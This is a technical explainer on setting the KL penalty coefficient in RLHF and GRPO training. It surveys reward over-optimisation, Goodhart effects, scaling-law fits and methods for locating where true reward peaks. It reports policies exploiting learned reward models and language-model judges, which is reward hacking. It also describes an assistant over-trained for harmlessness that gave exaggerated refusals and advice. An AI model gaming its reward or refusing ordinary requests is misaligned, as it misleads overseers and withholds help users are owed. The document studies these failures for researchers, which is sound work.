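GRPO puts k3, an estimate of the KL divergence, in the loss. The resulting gradient uses 1 − δ, where δ = ref/π, in place of the correct factor, log(π/ref). The two are nearly equal when the policy and reference probabilities are close. But when a response becomes 1,000 times likelier than it was under the reference model, the correct factor is 6.9, while 1 − δ can never exceed 1. The penalty therefore falls furthest below its correct value for responses that were rare and have become common, as spurious responses do.

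The three-response example shows how much this can matter if the whole response is a single token. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that k3 in the loss effectively penalises each token's KL divergence with the two models swapped. For a single token, the optimum is then no longer the tilted policy but

π(y) = β ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.704, this policy gives spurious responses 81% of the time, compared with 10% for the tilted policy. Its true reward is −1.54 instead of 0.97.

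Long responses usually have smaller changes per token. If a thousandfold increase in a response's probability is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token's log-ratio is only 0.035, and 1 − δ is within 2% of it. The approximation is poor when most of the increase comes from a few tokens, such as an opening phrase that the reward model scores highly.

Liu and colleagues prove that using k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Their proof treats the whole response as one action. Code that applies k2 token by token doesn't account for how an early token can lead to later text where the two models differ more.

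Shah and colleagues compared the placements by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. Training collapsed partially or completely at every β with k3 in the reward, and was unstable at several with k1 in the loss. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantages were 16% and 4%. All of these runs rewarded correct answers, so they show which implementations train well, but not whether they protect against a flawed reward model.

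Large runs often train on responses from a copy of the policy that is several updates old. In that case, none of the four placements that Shah and colleagues tested has an unbiased gradient. PPO corrects for the older copy by reweighting the combined reward and penalty, but Liu and colleagues find that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this correction for the KL term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the weighting that each form of the penalty needs in this setting.

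### One value under six conventions

Suppose a recipe uses β = 0.05, responses have 200 tokens, and raw scores have a standard deviation of 2 across a batch and 0.5 among responses to the same prompt. The table converts β into raw reward per nat of response-level KL divergence.

| Implementation | Equivalent coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score minus β × summed k1 | 0.05 |
| The same, normalised after the subtraction | 0.05 |
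| Score whitened over the batch, then minus β × summed k1 | 0.10 |
| GRPO with k3 in the loss | about 0.025, if each token changes little |
| Raw score minus β × per-token average of k1 | 0.00025 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |

The largest nonzero value is 400 times the smallest. Anyone copying a coefficient should do this conversion first, but recipes often omit the standard deviations needed for it.

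### Published coefficients

In early RLHF work, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted β to bring the KL divergence to a target. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team used k1 in the reward, as was usual then. According to Lambert, later recipes that kept the penalty returned to a small fixed β.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains models to give consistent answers to paraphrased questions, with documents retrieved for each question. It reports that DeepSeekMath (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a KL coefficient of β = 0.04.

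| Recipe | β | Reward scale | Placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Adjusted during the run | Learned reward model's score | Reward |
| DeepSeekMath, 2024 | 0.04 | Divided by group standard deviation | k3 in the loss |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.5 | Divided by group standard deviation | k1, k2 or k3 in the loss |
| Shah and colleagues, fresh responses | 0.05 to 1 | Correctness score, not divided | k1 or k3, in the reward or loss |
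| Shah and colleagues, older responses | 0.005 | Correctness score, not divided | k1 or k3, in the reward or loss |
| *Improving Consistency*, short answers | 0 | Similarity plus accuracy, divided by group standard deviation | None |
| *Improving Consistency*, long answers | 0.05 | Similarity only, divided by group standard deviation | Loss |
| Open-instruct, 2026 | 0.05 | Depends on the task | Loss |
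| GLM-5, Kimi K2 and K3, TMax | 0 | Varies | None |

The coefficient of 0.05 that appears three times has different meanings because the reward is measured in different units. Each unit of KL offsets 0.05 units of correctness in the runs of Shah and colleagues, but 0.05 of a group's standard deviation for the long answers in *Improving Consistency*. The similarity reward there is an overlap score between 0 and 1, so if a group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the equivalent coefficient on the raw score would be 0.0025.

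### Why checkable rewards allowed β to fall to zero

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* reports that the KL coefficient β in GRPO work fell from 0.04 to 0.001, and then to zero in several recipes. It attributes the decline to the use of rules to check answers, which leaves the policy no learned reward model to exploit. The covariance criterion leads to the same conclusion. If the proxy and true rewards are identical, their covariance is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. True reward then has no turning point, and lowering β never reduces the true reward at the optimum.

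The penalty also has drawbacks, because it requires a second model in memory and limits exploration. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, policies trained with lower values of β scored higher, and in their code-reasoning runs the policy trained without a penalty did best. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement. The TMax team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and chose β = 0.

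A KL penalty can still help when rewards are checkable. When Shah and colleagues trained on responses from older copies of the policy, a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised runs that were unstable without one. Lambert argues that in long tool-using tasks the more pressing problem is the gap between the policy being trained and the copy that generated the responses. Newer recipes address that gap directly, while a penalty for moving away from the starting model does so only indirectly.

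A checkable reward can also be incomplete. Reward rules for mathematics often give credit for an answer's format as well as its correctness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats an excessive focus on format as one of the failures to prevent.

The argument for β = 0 fails when the score comes from a learned reward model, because the score's covariance with true reward can become negative as training continues. It also fails when another language model judges the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. Although the judge was given the correct answers, true reward collapsed once the policy learned to exploit the judge. A reward based on reference answers is therefore safe to optimise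 without a penalty only if the checking is also reliable.

Many training runs mix mathematics problems with open-ended requests that a reward model scores. The penalised objective allows a different β for each type of prompt, so a team could set β to zero for the mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked, and keep it positive for the open-ended requests.

### Choosing β without correct answers

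The guidance in *Improving Consistency* comes from a setting where the reward is easy to exploit. Each response earns a reward for resembling the responses to other paraphrases of the same question, so a policy could score well by giving the same empty answer every time. The appendix recommends the following:

- If correct answers are available, add an accuracy term to the reward and set β to zero.
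- Without them, start from a small value such as 0.05. Choose among values by having a language model judge accuracy on a small held-out set. The training reward can't guide this choice, because it keeps rising as β falls.
- During training, raise β if responses share more and more wording while their judged accuracy or agreement in content falls. Shrinking or increasingly repetitive responses and a rapidly growing KL divergence are also warnings.

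The second point applies directly to learned reward models, but the value of 0.05 carries over much less well. It was used with answers of at most 64 tokens and rewards divided by the group's standard deviation. The appendix supports it with runs at 0.05 in which accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy was 59% on one long-answer dataset, against 61% for the untrained system, and 78% against 74% on another. The appendix doesn't compare these runs with β = 0 on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that the penalty prevented a collapse. On one short-answer dataset, training on consistency alone without a penalty raised exact-match accuracy from 42.0% to 51.5%.

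The judge is also a proxy, and Ackermann and colleagues' result is a reason to be cautious about it. A judge used only to compare a few finished runs is under far less optimisation pressure than one used as the training reward, but checking its verdicts against a sample of human judgements would still be useful.

### What to log and report beside β

A reader can interpret a coefficient, or convert it to another setup, if the report of a run includes:

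- **Reward scale:** the standard deviation of raw scores, both across the batch and among responses to the same prompt, at the start and during training.
- **Normalisation:** what the code divides by, and whether it does so before or after subtracting the penalty.
- **KL divergence:** the summed k1 estimate in nats per response, with the mean response length. A per-token average can go beside it, labelled as such.
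- **Token averaging:** whether it applies to the reward term, the KL term or both.
- **Estimator and placement:** k1, k2 or k3, in the reward or the loss, with any clamping. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three common libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.
- **Reference model:** which checkpoint it is, and whether the run ever replaced it with a newer one.
- **Age of the responses:** how many updates old the generating copy may be, and whether the code corrects the KL term for this.
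- **Course of the run:** the number of training steps, whether β changed, and the KL divergence at the checkpoint that the team kept.

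## Where true reward peaked in experiments

With real reward models, true reward also rises, flattens and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. Researchers have found this pattern when measuring true reward with human judgments, gold reward models and language models as judges. The KL divergence at the peak depends on the reward model and the training method, so a value from one experiment is a poor setting for another.

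### Summaries judged by people

The best-known human evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 trained summarisation policies to several KL divergences from the supervised model and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Labellers liked the summaries better after a little optimisation. At larger divergences, their approval fell while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and at the largest, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a hint of this a year earlier, when policies that could diverge further from the original model earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text, as Liu and colleagues recount in their paper on decoding-time realignment.

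The summarisation result matters because people, not another model, judged the summaries. It covers only one task, though, and because human labelling is expensive, most later work uses a substitute for human judgement to measure true reward.

### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistants and found that the proxy reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training.

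Their explanation is that KL divergence starts at zero, its minimum, so a small change in the policy affects it only at second order, while the same change affects the expected reward at first order. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

The tilted policy gives the slope of the line. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward among the reference model's responses, a weak tilt of strength 1/β raises the expected proxy reward by about σ²/β and adds about σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

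gain in proxy reward ≈ σ × √(2 × KL)

With σ = 1, the first nat of KL divergence raises the proxy reward by 1.41 points, and the next three nats together raise it by another 1.41. If the scores follow a normal distribution under the reference model, the formula is exact at any KL divergence, because tilting a normal distribution doesn't change its variance.

Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points of reward. When two responses differ by that much, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought that the penalty had very little effect for most of training and might be unnecessary. In runs like these, the number of training steps is the main limit on the KL divergence.

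True reward may not follow a straight line even when proxy reward does. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policies, the policies' ratings improved significantly during training but did not match the reward model's predictions.

Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model scored the policy lower than the other did.

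Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised one of their earlier policies for harmlessness and under-optimised it for helpfulness, so it had passed its turning point on some prompts and not reached it on others. The policy gave the same exaggerated advice whenever a question was remotely sensitive, such as telling users who voiced any displeasure to seek therapy. Refusing is easy to learn, and the harmlessness data contained few examples of excellent replies to harmful requests, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. A single β for all prompts would have had to compromise between the two kinds of prompt.

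### Fitted curves for gold reward

Gao and colleagues turned these observations into formulas. They used the gold model and proxies described in the first section, and kept 10% of the 100,000 labelled pairs for validation. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They ran PPO with β = 0 except when studying the KL penalty.

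Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R(d) the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. In both formulas, a determines the early gain and b determines the later decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula still predicted the gold reward well over the larger range. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to low KL divergences and checked it at higher ones, but this was not an advance prediction in the same sense. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the reference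 model. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but makes the formula extrapolate substantially worse.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach over-optimisation. Knowing that gold reward peaked at 8 nats under best-of-n would therefore be little help in predicting where it would peak in a PPO run. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher gold peak.

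The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n answer that a proxy with 12 million parameters chose at each n.

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
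| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and rises again. These are single draws, so the pattern is partly due to chance, but they show that one prompt says little about the average turning point. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, since it too is a learned model with its own biases.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

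Larger proxies allowed more optimization before true reward declined. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the results with the same a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Since log 1 is zero, R(1) equals a, so the fits imply that small and large proxies give about the same gain at one nat and differ in how soon the decline begins. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size. Lambert says in his lecture notes that the plots show true reward peaking later and declining more gently with larger proxies.

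More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the trend in the constants was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A team with more preference data could therefore allow a larger KL budget. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

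Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Because only two sizes were tested, this is weak evidence for reusing a small model's turning point on a much larger one.

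### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants with a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Choosing responses with high proxy rewards then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

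Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances this is half a point. The gain is smaller than the proxy reward suggests, but it never turns into a loss, so noise of this kind can't produce a peak.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between proxy and true reward changes outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better among the responses people compared, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at those lengths, adding more does not help. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

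"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between a and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, and the decline governed by b mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, a larger reward model lowers b because it is more robust on unfamiliar responses. This interpretation fits the best-of-n formula, where a is the initial slope. It fits the reinforcement learning formula less well, because the initial slope is infinite and the size of a relative to b depends on the unit of KL divergence. Measuring in bits instead of nats would raise a/b by 0.18 without changing the experiment.

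The other two categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. This would look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted laws might fail for models that could.

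### Locating the peak

The reinforcement-learning formula gives the turning point directly. Its slope is

a − b·log d − b

Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gain there is b × d*. For round numbers, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. Then a/b is 2.5, d* is exp(1.5) = 4.48, and the KL divergence at the peak is 4.48² = 20.1 nats. The gain is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79.

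Because a/b sits in an exponent, small errors in the fit move the estimated peak a long way. If the fit puts a/b at 2.75, which is 10% too high, the estimated peak is at 33 nats. Yet training to 33 nats costs only 4% of the available gain, because the curve is flat near its top. For any a and b, a policy at k times the best distance keeps a fraction

k(1 − log k)

of the best gain.

| Distance | d | KL (nats) | Gain in true reward | Share of best gain |
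| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the best | 2.24 | 5.0 | 1.52 | 85% |
| Estimated with a/b 10% too low | 3.49 | 12.2 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Best | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 100% |
| Estimated with a/b 10% too high | 5.75 | 33.1 | 1.73 | 96% |
| Double the best | 8.96 | 80.3 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 2.72 times the best | 12.2 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the distance loses 39% of the gain, while halving it loses 15%. For a weak tilt, d is about σ/(√2·β), so halving β roughly doubles the distance and doubling β roughly halves it. A team unsure of β should therefore favour the larger value.

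On other curves too, going past the peak loses more true reward than stopping short of it. In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at a distance of a/(2b). Half that distance keeps 75% of the gain, and double keeps none. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, doubling β from its best value keeps about half the gain, whereas halving it leaves true reward far below the reference model's. These percentages depend on the curve, and with a real reward model, true reward may drop more sharply than in the fitted formula.

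Improving the reward model can raise true reward more than locating the peak precisely. If a better proxy lowered b from 0.4 to 0.35 and left a unchanged, true reward would peak at 41 nats instead of 20, and the maximum gain would be 25% higher. Using a larger reward model is one way to get a better proxy, and researchers have also tried ensembles of reward models.

Gao and colleagues also apply the formula to retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. In the example, two rounds would double both the best distance and the best gain. The formula fails at very short distances, so they expect the benefit to stop at some number of rounds. Retraining also doesn't reduce the regressional part of the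 shortfall.

### Over-optimisation in direct preference methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the tilted policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself. For each comparison, training widens the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and β sets how wide a gap corresponds to a given preference. A prediction that people choose the preferred response 88% of the time requires a reward gap of 2, so the log-ratios must differ by 4 nats at β = 0.5 and by 20 nats at β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets the policy move a long way, as it does in RLHF.

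In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether these algorithms also have a turning point. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

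With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with a small β did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between settings mean little, but the pattern recurs across methods and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data.

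The form of the loss may explain why IPO moved less. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, so no finite gap minimises it. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1, and rises if the gap widens further. SLiC's loss is zero beyond the same point, so it doesn't penalise a wider gap, and SLiC behaved much like DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to these results, using the win rate in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. Their data therefore support a peak when true reward is plotted against d, but don't establish which formula describes it.

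Over-optimisation occurs even without a reward model to exploit, because the DPO loss constrains only the responses in the dataset. Finite data leave the probabilities of other responses loosely determined. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the loss, so a policy that gives them 1% each and the unseen C 98% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 50% each.

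To see whether this happens in training, Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree with three choices at each step and trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two paths. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods tended to move substantial probability onto paths outside the data. In the language-model experiments, accuracy at predicting preferences was also of little use for detecting the decline in win rate, and for DPO and SLiC it had almost no relation to the win rate. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove the decline.

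Liu and colleagues give an example of going too far, using Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference model gives instructions, while the trained model refuses. When they strengthen the tilt tenfold, which corresponds to dividing β by ten, the model still refuses, but its words run together and the answer starts to lose coherence.

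### Whether the penalty did more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalties with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a stronger penalty, the KL divergence levelled off instead of continuing to grow. But at a given KL divergence, a penalised policy earned the same gold reward as an unpenalised one, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping.

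Policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised policies at the same KL divergence. This fits the theory, since the penalty pushes training towards the tilted policy, which has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence. Gold reward did not measurably improve, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

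If the result holds generally, a team could train without a penalty, save checkpoints and keep the best one. Timing would then matter more, because without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On the fitted curve, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose 39% of its gain by step 2,000. A suitable penalty makes the policy settle, which leaves more time to notice a problem.

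Gao and colleagues report some evidence that this result is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, which slows the growth of the KL divergence from the starting model. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. A gold reward model may also miss some damage that people would notice, such as a loss of variety.

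Later papers often repeat the conclusion without testing it again. For example, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that the penalty may not improve performance. Their experiments compare the penalty with gradient regularization, which steers training towards policies where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. Gradient regularization achieved a higher win rate in RLHF, as judged by a GPT model. This suggests that a restraint not based on KL divergence can improve true reward, but it doesn't establish whether a KL penalty beats early stopping at the same divergence. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, confirms a different result, that quality improves with model size.

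### What newer experiments confirm

The experiments with human labellers, GPT-3 and Pythia date from 2020 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. Over-optimisation still occurs in newer models. For example, a Qwen2.5 policy collapsed when Ackermann and colleagues trained it against a language-model judge in 2026. A collapse under one judge is no evidence that the older formulas, or their constants, apply to newer models.

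*DAPO* (2025), a method for training models on long mathematical reasoning, removes the KL term on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. Its reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer, so its success without a KL penalty isn't evidence of where true reward peaks under a learned reward model.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) comes closer to the older experiments. It varies the KL coefficient on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, and plots the final reward-model score on held-out prompts against the KL divergence. The score doesn't rise steadily, which the paper attributes to considerable training noise. If every run reached the exact optimum for its coefficient, the reward-model score could only rise with KL divergence, so the dips come from the training runs and not from a turning point in true reward. Noise of that size could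 also create a false peak in a sweep with one run per coefficient, so a team would need repeated runs before trusting a small difference between neighbouring values.

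## Estimating the coefficient before the full training run

A team can narrow down β before a full training run. The check that takes the least compute reweights responses from the reference model and needs no training. The scores from this check can also locate the turning point of best-of-n sampling, and a formula gives a rough estimate of how the KL budget should grow with the amount of preference data. A sweep takes the most compute because every value of β needs its own run, but a decoding method can fill in values between the runs.

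### Reweighting a pool of reference responses

Because the tilted policy only reweights the reference model's responses, a large sample of them can stand in for it at any β. For each prompt, draw S responses, score each one with the proxy to get r, and have a trusted judge score it to get t. Response i then receives the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ exp(rⱼ/β)

The estimated true reward at that β is Σ wᵢ tᵢ, and the estimated KL divergence is Σ wᵢ log(S wᵢ). Averaging each estimate over prompts gives one point of the curve. Changing β changes only the weights, so the same samples and reward scores give the whole curve.

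*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies this method to 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, just over a million responses in total, and uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. A team using human judges can have them judge a sample instead. At a low β, nearly all the weight is on the top-scoring responses, so the team can sample those at a higher rate than the rest and divide each judged response's weight by its probability of being selected.

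The number of responses per prompt in the pool, S, limits how far the curve reaches. The estimated KL divergence peaks at log S, when one response has all the weight. For 8,192 responses, that is 9.01 nats. Reaching 20 nats would require at least e²⁰ responses per prompt, or about 485 million. Reinforcement learning runs often reach tens of nats, so the curve can cover only the beginning of such a run.

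The estimate becomes unreliable well before 9 nats. The effective number of responses behind a weighted average is 1/Σ wᵢ², which is about S × exp(−2 × KL) if the proxy rewards follow a normal distribution. With S = 8,192 responses, this is about 150 at 2 nats, 20 at 3 nats and fewer than 3 at 4 nats. More prompts reduce the noise in the average but do not remove the bias from high-scoring responses missing from every pool.

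The estimate's main weakness is that it can't account for those missing responses. In the example with three kinds of response, suppose that spurious responses have a reference probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand. At β = 0.15, the exact tilted policy gives a spurious response 86% of the time and has a true reward of about −1.4. But a pool of 8,192 responses has a 99% chance of containing no spurious ones. The estimated true reward would then be 2.0 and the estimated KL divergence 2.3 nats, far below the 9-nat limit, so nothing in the estimate would look wrong.

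If the same kind of spurious response were equally rare on all 128 prompts, there would be a 65% chance of at least one among the million responses. But one such response would affect only one prompt, so it would lower the average true reward by at most 4/128, or about 0.03. Someone should therefore read the top few responses to every prompt as well as checking the average.

Sampling settings also limit what a pool can show. For example, Aouad and colleagues capped each response at 1,024 tokens, so their pool could not show a policy learning to write answers longer than that.

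If true reward falls while the effective sample is still large, that is good evidence against lowering β, but true reward that keeps rising is much weaker evidence that a lower β is safe.

### HedgeTune and the turning point of best-of-n

Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the turning point of sampling methods such as best-of-n. It takes the proxy and true scores of a pool of responses and does the following:

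1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate how the average true reward changes as n increases. Under best-of-n, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the relative rate at which this density changes with n is 1/n + log u. The slope of true reward is therefore the average of t × (1/n + log u) under best-of-n.
3. Find the n at which the slope is zero, by bisection or Newton's method, and round it to a whole number.

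The factor 1/n + log u is negative below the percentile exp(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 the boundary is 0.905, so a slightly larger n moves probability from the bottom 90.5% of responses to the top 9.5%. True reward rises if the responses that gain probability are better on average than those that lose it. This condition plays the same role for best-of-n as the covariance criterion does for the tilted policy.

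HedgeTune handles two other methods in the same way. In soft best-of-n, the softened version of best-of-n mentioned earlier, it tunes how steeply the weights rise with the scores. The other method, Best-of-Poisson, sets n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted policy with the same expected proxy reward, so it closely approximates sampling from that policy and takes little compute.

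#### The single-extremum theorem

Searching for one zero makes sense only if there is one to find. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It applies to any family of sampling distributions with a strength parameter, such as n, under three conditions:

- For any two strengths, the density at the higher one divided by the density at the lower one increases with u.
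- The relative rate at which the density changes with the strength also increases with u.
- True reward is bounded and non-negative. (Adding a constant can always make a bounded reward non-negative.)

Best-of-n meets the conditions on the density, since the ratio of two of its densities is proportional to a positive power of u.

The example with a fourth kind of response disproved the theorem for tilted policies, and best-of-n has counterexamples too. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise.

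| n | Average true reward |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |

The average peaks near n = 3 and has a trough at a larger n. The proof misapplies a result by the mathematician Karlin, which limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as the distribution shifts. The function that the proof averages, t × (1/n + log u), is not fixed because it changes with n.

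The conclusion holds for best-of-n, as it does for tilting, if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. That is a reasonable guess for many reward models, but a team with a judged pool doesn't have to rely on it. Plotting true reward for every n up to the size of the pool will show any second turning point in that range.

#### Results

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as proxy reward rose. HedgeTune found where true reward peaked. When the two rewards disagreed only on the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned weighting achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from around n = 50.

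A more realistic test used an existing reward model as the gold model and proxies with 44 million parameters. Khalaf and colleagues trained the proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune again located the peak wherever true reward rose and then fell. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was to keep the reference model unchanged. These tests show that the algorithm works when true scores are available for the pool, but not that it can find a turning point without them.

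#### Why matching KL does not carry the result over to training

It is tempting to find the best n, compute its KL divergence and train a policy until it reaches the same divergence. This already fails for exact optima, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while tilting also depends on their size. The original three-response example, with one spurious response in a thousand, shows the difference:

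| Policy | KL (nats) | Spurious share | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n at its peak, n = 38 | 2.19 | 3.7% | 1.81 |
| Tilted policy with the same KL, β = 0.545 | 2.19 | 24% | 0.74 |
| Tilted policy at its peak, β = 0.704 | 1.18 | 10% | 0.97 |

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling gives 2.66 nats for n = 38, but this is only an upper bound when many responses have the same score. At the KL divergence where best-of-n reaches its turning point, the tilted policy is already well past its own turning point.

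Trained policies differ in a second way, which works in the opposite direction. A policy's KL divergence from the reference model is the sum of the divergence between their distributions of proxy reward and the average divergence among responses with the same proxy reward. The second term is zero for best-of-n and tilting, because they treat equally scored responses alike. Reinforcement learning also changes wording and style in ways that don't affect the score, which adds to the KL divergence. This probably partly explains why Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

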